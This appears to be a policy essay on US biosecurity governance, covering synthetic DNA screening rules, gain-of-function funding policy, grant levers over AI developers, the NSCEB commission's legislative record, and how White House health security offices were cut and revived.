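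The earlier rules already included a plan to lower the screening limit to 50 nucleotides. They required suppliers to screen orders of 200 nucleotides or more until 13 October 2026, when the limit was due to fall to 50, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's explanation to suppliers. The new policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will not be fully in force until about 11 October 2027, so the country may adopt the lower limit a year later than previously planned. However, the new policy adds independent tests of the screeners, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers' own assurances.

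The policy depends almost entirely on NIST, which must write the standards for screening and for verifying customers, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for finding them, standardise the reports, and test whether screeners and suppliers can be tricked. The policy says that NIST will do this "subject to the availability of funding". The federal centre that tests AI models is also part of NIST, so the government now expects the same modestly funded agency to check both the models and the DNA suppliers.

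### Is the policy real progress?

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, sees the new US rules on synthetic DNA as a change because suppliers used to take part voluntarily and somebody will now verify what they do. He also doubts whether NIST can do so much in so little time when its funding is uncertain (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report of a news story in the journal *Science*).

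Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse harder. But he complains that someone could split a dangerous order among several suppliers, in pieces too short for anyone to screen, and that the policy will give universities' biosafety officers much more work. He also objects that it covers only researchers with federal funding, though he hopes suppliers will respond by screening all their customers.

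Whether DNA suppliers meet the new standard depends on how much they sell to federal grantees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting it costs a supplier $300,000 a year. A firm that sells grantees $30 million of DNA a year will readily pay that, and may find it simpler to screen all its customers. A firm that earns $100,000 a year from grantees would lose money by meeting the standard, so it will probably stay out, and an attacker would look for this kind of firm.

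The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the same argument about suppliers that serve only private customers. It wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into one law covering every supplier, reseller and machine maker, whether or not the buyer has a grant. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. A law would also be harder for a later president to undo.

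A public list of approved suppliers could also help attackers find firms that might not screen. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the group's further goal of "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a bad actor should not be able to tell which firms might let an order through. Researchers need a list to know where they may buy, but the list also shows which firms are missing. Some of those firms will screen anyway, so an attacker could not be sure, but a law that covered every supplier would remove the problem.

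王 also reports broader doubts from Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University. The policy applies only in the United States. It covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy those back but does not require them to. People can also alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She thinks screening is necessary, but wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other preparations that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

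Her first point has a partial answer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign firms that want American customers would have to follow them. That should work for large exporters in Europe and Asia, but it would have little effect on a small foreign supplier with no American customers, for the same reason the funding rule fails with small firms at home. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large DNA companies can afford checks that would ruin a new competitor, so their support for regulation, though welcome, is partly self-interested.

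The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA in the country, including private companies. This gives it a wider reach than the American policy but, unlike that policy, it is voluntary and has no penalties. British research funders could add penalties for the laboratories they fund by copying the American clause.

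Endy seems right that the policy is progress. The critics' remaining complaints are mostly about things grant conditions can never do, but the government could fix NIST's funding at once. If NIST cannot test the screeners, the country will go back to trusting suppliers' own statements, despite having more rules.

### How outside advice shaped the rules on dangerous research

A second set of grant conditions covers which experiments the government will pay for. An outside advisory board had much more influence on these conditions than on the rules for DNA orders.

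The health department set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, on the advice of the National Academies. The board has up to 25 voting members, and the NIH runs it. It can recommend how the government should treat dual-use research, but it cannot stop an experiment or a publication.

The board's hardest case came in 2011, when a Dutch team and an American team each wrote a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The NIH had paid for both projects. That December the board recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the results without the methods. It had never asked for such a restriction before, and nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details only to scientists who needed them.

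Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication because they thought the findings could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. At the end of March the board read revised papers and heard a secret briefing. It then voted unanimously to support publishing the American paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the Dutch one, and both soon appeared in full.

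Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against the Dutch paper, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to secure a vote in its favour. The NIH disagreed, but its response was unlikely to convince anyone because it had funded the experiments and ran the board judging them. A government can avoid this conflict of interest by placing such a board in a department that does not fund the research.

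The episode also showed that a review just before publication comes too late, because by then the virus exists and several people know how to make it. During the board's March meeting, the government told funding agencies to look for dual-use risks in their projects, in a new policy that listed 15 pathogens and toxins. The board then did not meet for almost two years, and in July 2014 the NIH replaced 11 of the board's original members.

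In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to replace the pause with a permanent rule. The pause covered some work that few people considered reckless, including attempts to develop laboratory animals for testing MERS treatments, and the NIH later exempted several projects.

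NSABB concluded in a May 2016 report that most gain-of-function work needed no new oversight, but that a small group of experiments should get an extra review before the government funded them. OSTP adopted much of this in guidance of January 2017. The health department put its own version into force in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause.

The extra review handled only a few projects in its first years, partly because the funding agency decided which ones to send. In early 2023, NSABB advised the government to extend the review to many more pathogens. OSTP did so in a May 2024 policy, which also merged the separate sets of rules and gave universities a year to prepare.

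The executive order of 5 May 2025, which also reopened the DNA framework, came the day before the 2024 rules were due to take effect. It stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave OSTP 120 days to replace those rules. It required OSTP to work with the national security adviser and the funding agencies but gave NSABB no role. It is unclear whether the board still meets.

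The replacement policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the 12-page policy ends federal support for the most dangerous experiments at home and for some research abroad, and expands independent review of other experiments. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in The Wall Street Journal that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. NSABB's approach, by contrast, allowed the government to fund a dangerous experiment if the likely benefits justified it.

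Supporters of a ban argue that reviewers cannot estimate those benefits reliably and that the harm from one escaped virus could outweigh all of them. Others prefer to review each project because broad definitions also catch useful work, as the 2014 pause did. The new definition is broad enough to cover any change that makes an agent more dangerous. That could include adapting a virus to infect mice, which vaccine researchers sometimes do, so the definition's effect will depend heavily on who decides what counts as dangerous.

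The government was no faster without its outside advisers. OSTP took about eight months to turn NSABB's 2016 advice into guidance and a little over a year to act on its 2023 advice. The 2025 order stopped funding immediately, but the detailed policy took 14 months. Three cases are weak evidence, and the White House had fewer biosecurity staff during the last one. Still, advice from a board that has already studied the subject should shorten drafting, and the board's published reasons would help universities interpret an unclear definition.

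The 2026 policy treats AI separately. Its rules cover grantees who plan to make or modify a dangerous agent, even if a computer produced the design. They do not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves what the policy calls an "entity of concern". OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor this kind of research.

That is a sensible limit for a ban, since much ordinary biology now uses such software and a design on a screen cannot infect anyone. It is less sensible as a limit on reporting. The university laboratory that found an AI model helping students to redesign a virus could have done the whole test on computers. The policy would probably not forbid that work, but the new group should still hear about the result. OSTP could ask funding agencies to add a grant condition requiring researchers to report in confidence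 to a named office if they find that a model gives serious help with a dangerous agent.

### Why grants give governments less influence over AI

The government also has a plan for AI research, the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the National Science and Technology Council published in 2016 and revised in 2019 and 2023. Making AI systems safe and secure has been one of its main strategies from the start. The 2016 edition called for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and the 2023 edition named existential risk from more general AI among the long-term dangers.

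The plan sets out funding priorities for agencies but contains no budget. In spring 2025, OSTP asked for public comments on a new edition. The AI Action Plan left research on controlling AI to that edition, which was apparently still unfinished in August 2026.

Funding for safety research has been small. The National Science Foundation's main programme on the subject, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, began in 2023 with about $20 million over two years, some of it from the private funder Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute announced a comparable fund, the Alignment Project, with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities to support outside researchers.

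These grants can pay for evidence that companies have little reason to produce, such as a larger version of Hong's laboratory trial with novices. But they give the government hardly any control over how companies build AI, because a condition on a university grant cannot affect a model that a company trains with its own money on its own computers. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

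A government could still copy the DNA policy's approach of influencing suppliers through their customers. Federal grantees in biology now use commercial AI models every day. Their funding agencies could restrict grant spending on AI to models whose developers let government testers examine them before release, and could publish a list of those models. Universities would not need to assess the models themselves, just as they do not have to assess DNA screeners.

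This rule would probably be weaker than the DNA version. Researchers with federal grants are important customers for DNA suppliers, but they account for a small part of a leading AI company's sales, so a developer that disliked the tests could afford to lose their business. The rule might also push researchers towards models that anyone can download for free, unless it covered using models as well as buying them. The testers would need enough staff to examine each model quickly, or scientists would have to keep using old ones.

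The government has a better chance where it offers something companies cannot easily buy. Through the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, the administration wants to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, and biotechnology is one of its priorities. That December, the Department of Energy signed agreements for the mission with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The department's national laboratories hold valuable scientific data and some of the world's largest computers. It could make pre-release testing and prompt incident reports a condition of access to them.

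Even then, a company could decline. If a developer wants nothing from the government, only a law could require it to have its models tested.

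## Getting advice acted on and keeping the body alive

Some recommendations need a new law, but most advisory bodies can only publish them and hope a legislator takes an interest. The US Congress sometimes sets up a temporary commission with a set subject, budget and closing date, and expects it to produce proposals ready for a vote.

### How a temporary commission turns advice into law

Because a statute creates the commission, a president who dislikes its work cannot close it by order. Some of its members may be sitting legislators, who hear the evidence and can later sponsor the bills. The staff often write its recommendations as bill text, which a busy congressional office can introduce within days. Turning a paragraph of advice into legislation might take that office months. The commission's closing date gives members a reason to finish and assures Congress that it is not creating another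 permanent agency.

These commissions usually try to get their recommendations into the annual defence policy act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Legislators attach hundreds of provisions to it that would not get a vote of their own.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in the defence act of August 2018, became the model for commissions on technology. The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, but no sitting legislators. A privacy group sued for access to the commission's work, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the open-meeting rules for advisory committees.

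The AI commission began sending Congress recommendations well before its final report. In 2020 it sent a batch every few months, early enough for that year's defence bill. The resulting act became law in January 2021 and made the Pentagon's AI centre report to the deputy secretary of defense, which was close to what the commission wanted. The commission published its final report in March 2021, with more than 700 pages including draft bills, and closed that October.

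The commission's largest requests failed. It wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026, but Congress provided far less. It also wanted a technology council under the vice president, which nobody created. Even the change at the Pentagon did not last long, because officials merged the AI centre into a bigger office in 2022.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 act, was more successful with a big request. In March 2020 it recommended a national cyber director in the White House, and Congress created the post less than ten months later. Four of the commission's 14 members were sitting legislators, some of whom served on the committees that write the defence bill. That probably helped, although cyber attacks were also a familiar problem by then, and a new White House post costs far less than $32 billion.

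### NSCEB's plan for biotechnology

Congress again included legislators when it created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Its 12 members include Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Young chairs the commission. NSCEB is part of the legislative branch, which is generally exempt from the open-meeting rules that applied to the AI commission.

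NSCEB published its plan, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, on 8 April 2025, after more than 1,800 consultations and a review of classified material. The commission argued that China had treated biotechnology as a priority for 20 years and that the United States had about three years to respond before it fell behind, perhaps for good. It made 49 recommendations to Congress and asked for at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract private investment.

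The plan opens with a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. Its director, appointed by the president, would coordinate departments on competition and regulation. The commissioners also wanted each department to make a senior official responsible for biotechnology. A separate Office of Global Competition Analysis would compare American technology with that of rival countries and have a foresight function. Its foresight would be narrower than Finland's or Singapore's, because an office set up to study competitors may miss dangers unrelated to them.

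NSCEB's *Legislative Drafts* include a bill to give Congress its own science and technology adviser. Another would write into law the technology assessment office at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog. That office does some of the work that the Office of Technology Assessment did until 1995.

In an interview with The Washingtonian, which NSCEB (2026) reprinted in part, Young said that "our job in government is to deal with tail risks", meaning unlikely catastrophes. But the commissioners mostly wrote about industrial and military competition. Of the 18 recommendations in their executive summary, only one, on safe and responsible research, is mainly about accidents and misuse. Congress could therefore adopt most of the plan and do little about an engineered pandemic. Fear of China wins votes from both parties, and commissioners who need those votes may give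 less space to dangers that attract less support.

### What Congress did with the 49 recommendations

The day after the report came out, all four legislators introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create the coordination office, according to The National Law Review. By September 2025 about half the recommendations had appeared in bills, and more than a dozen became law that December in the fiscal 2026 defence act, according to the online encyclopedia article *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) described the defence act as a joint investment in biotechnology by Congress and the Pentagon.

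The commission keeps its own running count of provisions in law, which stood at 21 on 1 January 2026 (NSCEB). The count can exceed the number of recommendations because several provisions may carry out a single recommendation. The table shows NSCEB's counts for April and May, and the August figures from its September newsletter.

| Date in 2026 | Recommendations that either chamber has acted on | Stand-alone bills | Provisions signed into law |
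| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 April | 34 | 14 | 25 |
| 1 May | 35 | 21 | 26 |
| 1 August | 40 | 32 | 26 |

In four months the number of bills more than doubled, but the number of enacted provisions rose by one. The 26 provisions enacted by August reflected 25 of the 49 recommendations "either in full or in part", a success rate of just over half. Counting every recommendation with some legislative action would raise the rate on the same day to 82% (40 of 49).

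More provisions may follow. Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that both armed services committees added biotechnology measures to their versions of the fiscal 2027 defence bill in June, and that the House committee released the final text on 8 December. Congress still had to pass it. The research provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include prizes for biotechnology that the Pentagon could use, a pilot of portable biomanufacturing equipment for troops, and a pilot of "cloud laboratories", which customers operate remotely. Cloud laboratories could speed up useful research, but Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, wants such businesses to screen their customers more widely.

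The coordination office has made much less progress. In September 2026, 17 months after the commissioners introduced their bill, Young was still arguing for a leader who "has the president's ear" (Maddox, 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*). If the current Congress does not create the office before it ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill without the commission, whose authority runs out on 31 December 2026.

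A proposal for a smaller, related office has advanced further in Congress. In August 2026 both chambers' farm bills included a biotechnology office for the agriculture department, with $1 million a year until 2031, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026). It would bring together work that several of the department's agencies now do separately, but it could not settle disputes between the department and other parts of government.

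### Why the count misleads

A simple count could treat the agriculture office and the $15 billion request as one recommendation each, which is its largest problem. The request averages $3 billion a year, 3,000 times the cost of the office. NSCEB's summary for August gives the number of states its members had visited (27) and the number of organisations at its events (more than 500), but not how much of the $15 billion Congress had provided. A defence policy act can authorise a programme, but the programme usually cannot start until Congress provides money in a separate spending act.

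Commissioners also sponsor their own proposals. Khanna sponsors two workforce bills that NSCEB promoted in September, and the agriculture office comes from a bill by Padilla and Young. Young introduced a bill for an Office of Global Competition Analysis in 2023, two years before his commission recommended one. This is by design, since legislators serve on the commission to carry its ideas back to Congress. But it means that the number of bills introduced reflects the commissioners' own effort more than anyone else's agreement.

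Congress was already considering some measures before NSCEB published its report. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill on joint research by the energy and agriculture departments as one that could address part of a recommendation. The House passed that bill on 24 March 2025, two weeks before the report. The fiscal 2026 defence act restricted federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, much as NSCEB had recommended, but the House had passed an earlier version of those restrictions in September 2024.

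Executive action is just as hard to attribute. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury issued a rule on American investment abroad that covers biotechnology, and NSCEB (2026) announced that the department had acted on its recommendation. But President Trump had told officials in February 2025 to consider such limits, before the commission published its report. The commission may have stopped officials from dropping biotechnology from the rule, or it may have made no difference, and only people who took part in the decision would know which.

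Still, having half the recommendations adopted in less than 16 months, even if only in part, is a good result when most bills in Congress never pass. A commission can also deserve credit for a bill that predates it, if its staff improved the text or persuaded a committee to include it. But it would be a mistake to assume that all 25 happened because of the commission.

### A fairer scorecard

A better score would weight each recommendation by its importance, record how much of it the government carried out, and subtract what would probably have happened anyway:

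credit = importance × share carried out × (1 − chance that it would have happened anyway)

Here is an example with three recommendations and invented numbers.

| Recommendation | Importance | Share carried out | Chance it would have happened anyway | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination office | 10 | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| Ban on certain suppliers | 6 | 80% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Staff training | 2 | 100% | 50% | 1.0 |

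On a simple count, this commission scores two out of three, or 67%. The score falls to 38% (6.8 out of 18 points) if it includes importance and completeness, and to 12% if it also allows for what would have happened without the commission.

The result depends on numbers that somebody has to choose, so outsiders should set the importance of each recommendation when the report comes out, before anyone knows which ones will pass. The last column will always be a guess, but evaluators can improve it by checking whether a similar bill already existed, whether the final law copies the commission's wording, and how similar bills without the commission's support fared in the same Congress. They could also publish a range instead of a single figure.

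The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) follows up its recommendations for years and closes one as implemented only when it has evidence of what the agency did. Agencies have typically carried out about three-quarters of its recommendations after four years. Many of these are small administrative fixes, so a commission that proposes new White House offices should not expect to match that rate.

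The 9/11 Commission investigated the attacks of 2001. After it closed, its members continued as a private group, and in December 2005 they graded the government's response to their 41 recommendations. They gave one A-minus, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds, five Fs and two incompletes. Readers learned much more from these grades than they would have from a count of enacted provisions, although the members were grading the response to their own recommendations.

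The Cyberspace Solarium Commission also has a private successor, which reviews the commission's recommendations every year. In 2025 the successor reported that nearly a quarter of the recommendations it had counted as fully implemented no longer were, largely because of cuts to staff and programmes. NSCEB's count has no category for such reversals, and somebody else will have to track implementation after December. Congress could ask GAO to do it for five years, which would cost little and would mean that the people who wrote the plan no longer track its progress.

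### When a new president closes the office

A reversal can happen without any change in the law. Over almost thirty years, both parties have cut White House work on health security in quiet periods and rebuilt it after a scare. President Clinton's National Security Council (NSC) gained a health adviser, Kenneth Bernard, in 1998. President Bush's staff dropped the post in 2001 and brought Bernard back after the anthrax letters that autumn. The Obama administration folded the work into a broader unit in 2009, then created a separate directorate for global health security after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

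In May 2018 John Bolton, the new national security adviser, merged the global health directorate with units that dealt with arms control and weapons of mass destruction. The directorate's head, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, left at the same time and had no direct successor.

The merger attracted little attention until Covid-19. In March 2020 Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate when it was new, argued in The Washington Post that the country had lost valuable time because no White House office was clearly responsible for preparing for a pandemic. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged unit, replied in the same newspaper that the NSC staff had grown too large. He argued that the merger had put people with overlapping expertise in one team, and that biodefence specialists had kept working there.

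Morrison was right that people remained, but they may have had less influence, since a director with three subjects has less time to press any one of them on the national security adviser. The old directorate had also written a 69-page guide for the first weeks of an outbreak, which included a question about whether hospitals had enough protective equipment. Officials in 2020 called the guide dated and thought newer policies had replaced it. Hospitals then ran short of protective equipment. But senior officials received warnings in January 2020 and were slow to act on them, so a separate directorate might not have changed much.

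President Biden restored the directorate on 21 January 2021, his first full day in office, and Cameron came back to lead it. Panjabi later succeeded her and led it during the bird flu scare of 2023.

Congress wanted a more durable body, so in December 2022 it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute. The office opened the following summer. According to The Jerusalem Post, by the end of Biden's term the White House biosecurity team had about 30 people, who coordinated the federal agencies that handle biological hazards and gave scientific guidance to senior officials. The figure comes from three former government officials, and people who helped to build a team may be inclined to defend its size.

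The second Trump administration dismantled most of this. In January 2025 it sent about 160 NSC staff back to the departments that had lent them while it reviewed their work. It hired Gerald Parker, an experienced biodefence official, to lead what remained, but he left that July. At times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration shut the NSC's health security unit and the pandemic office that Congress had created, and broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats.

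The administration reopened the pandemic office in spring 2026, after Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

A White House official told The Washington Post that the administration was strengthening Biden-era policies, which the official called limited, but did not answer questions about staff. Some evidence suggests that work moved elsewhere. A former health official who had led the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines was at the Pentagon, looking for ways to use AI against pandemics and biological weapons. In August 2026 the White House was starting an initiative that involved its cyber security office and a senior health official. A president who thinks the NSC should only coordinate and that specialists belong in departments could defend this arrangement.

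Critics can answer that moving specialists to departments increases the need for coordination. A Pentagon programme can develop a vaccine, but it has no authority over what the health department buys. They can also point to the delayed rules on DNA orders, since the team that might have written them had gone. The reopening of the pandemic office is probably their best evidence, because an administration that had considered the office unnecessary turned to it once an outbreak had started.

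Reopening an office after a danger appears is a poor plan for engineered pathogens. New staff need security clearances and have to know whom to call in a dozen agencies. Governments have some time to respond to Ebola because it spreads mainly through direct contact with bodily fluids, but they might have very little with a virus built to spread through the air.

### What protects a body from the next government

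Designers usually suggest protecting the body with a statute, a separate budget, career staff, and someone who needs its work. The cases in the table had different combinations of these protections.

| Body | Created by statute? | Who controls money and staff | Who needs it in a quiet year | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSC health security unit | No | The White House, with many staff on loan | Few people | Merged in 2018, restored in 2021, then shut |
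| White House pandemic office | Yes | The White House | Few people | Shut, then reopened in 2026 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Yes | Congress | Congressional committees | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Yes | The White House, but Congress funds it and the Senate confirms its head | Departments whose cyber budgets it reviews | Survived the change of president in 2025 |
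| UK AI Security Institute | No | A government department | Ministers, and developers who want their models tested | Survived the change of government in 2024, with a new name and a narrower focus |

A statute did not keep the pandemic office open, because Congress cannot easily make a president fill a post it has created. But the law probably made the office easier to revive, since the administration could hire people in 2026 without designing anything new.

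The National Biotechnology Coordination Office, NSCEB's main proposal, would sit in the Executive Office of the President under a director whom the president appoints, much like the pandemic office. A president could leave it empty in the same way unless Congress adds safeguards. The law could name an official to take charge when the director's post is vacant and require an annual public report to Congress. If the office were empty, legislators and journalists would notice the missed report. The Super Intelligence Force has no statute, so no office would remain if it stopped operating.

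Funding can matter more than legal authority. Congress never repealed the law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment, but the office closed when Congress stopped funding it. Congress can protect a White House office from a president by giving it a separate line in the budget, but nothing similar protects a congressional office from Congress. NSCEB's draft bill would give GAO's technology assessors a firmer legal basis, and it would be worth asking for several years of funding at the same time.

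Career staff help a body survive if it employs them itself. The NSC borrows many of its specialists, which lets a president assemble a team in weeks and disband it in a day. British civil servants normally keep their jobs when ministers change, which is one reason the AI Security Institute, created under a Conservative government, could continue under a Labour one. Both governments also wanted the institute, so its survival is weak evidence of whether career staff could save a body that ministers wanted to close.

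JASON, a group of scientists who have studied defence problems for the US government since 1960, is the clearest example of an advisory body saved by an agency that used its advice. In 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's contract lapse. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons relied on the group for technical reviews and took over the contract within weeks. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep using JASON. The fiscal 2027 defence bill would change the group's advisory role again and write the Pentagon's own Science, Technology, and Innovation Board into law.

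Biosecurity staff have no equivalent customer in a quiet year. Their users appear during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards, which fits the pattern of cuts and revivals since 1998. The National Cyber Director is better placed because departments have to deal with the office whenever they prepare a budget. These are only a few cases, and because cyber attacks happen every week, the office might have survived without the budget reviews.

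A government could still copy the idea by giving a biosecurity office a regular task that others depend on. It could review each department's spending on pandemic preparation, or decide which dangerous experiments need outside review before they receive federal money. Officials who needed its answer every month would complain if it stopped responding. But routine work tends to fill the whole week, so the office would also need a few people whose only job was to look ten years ahead.
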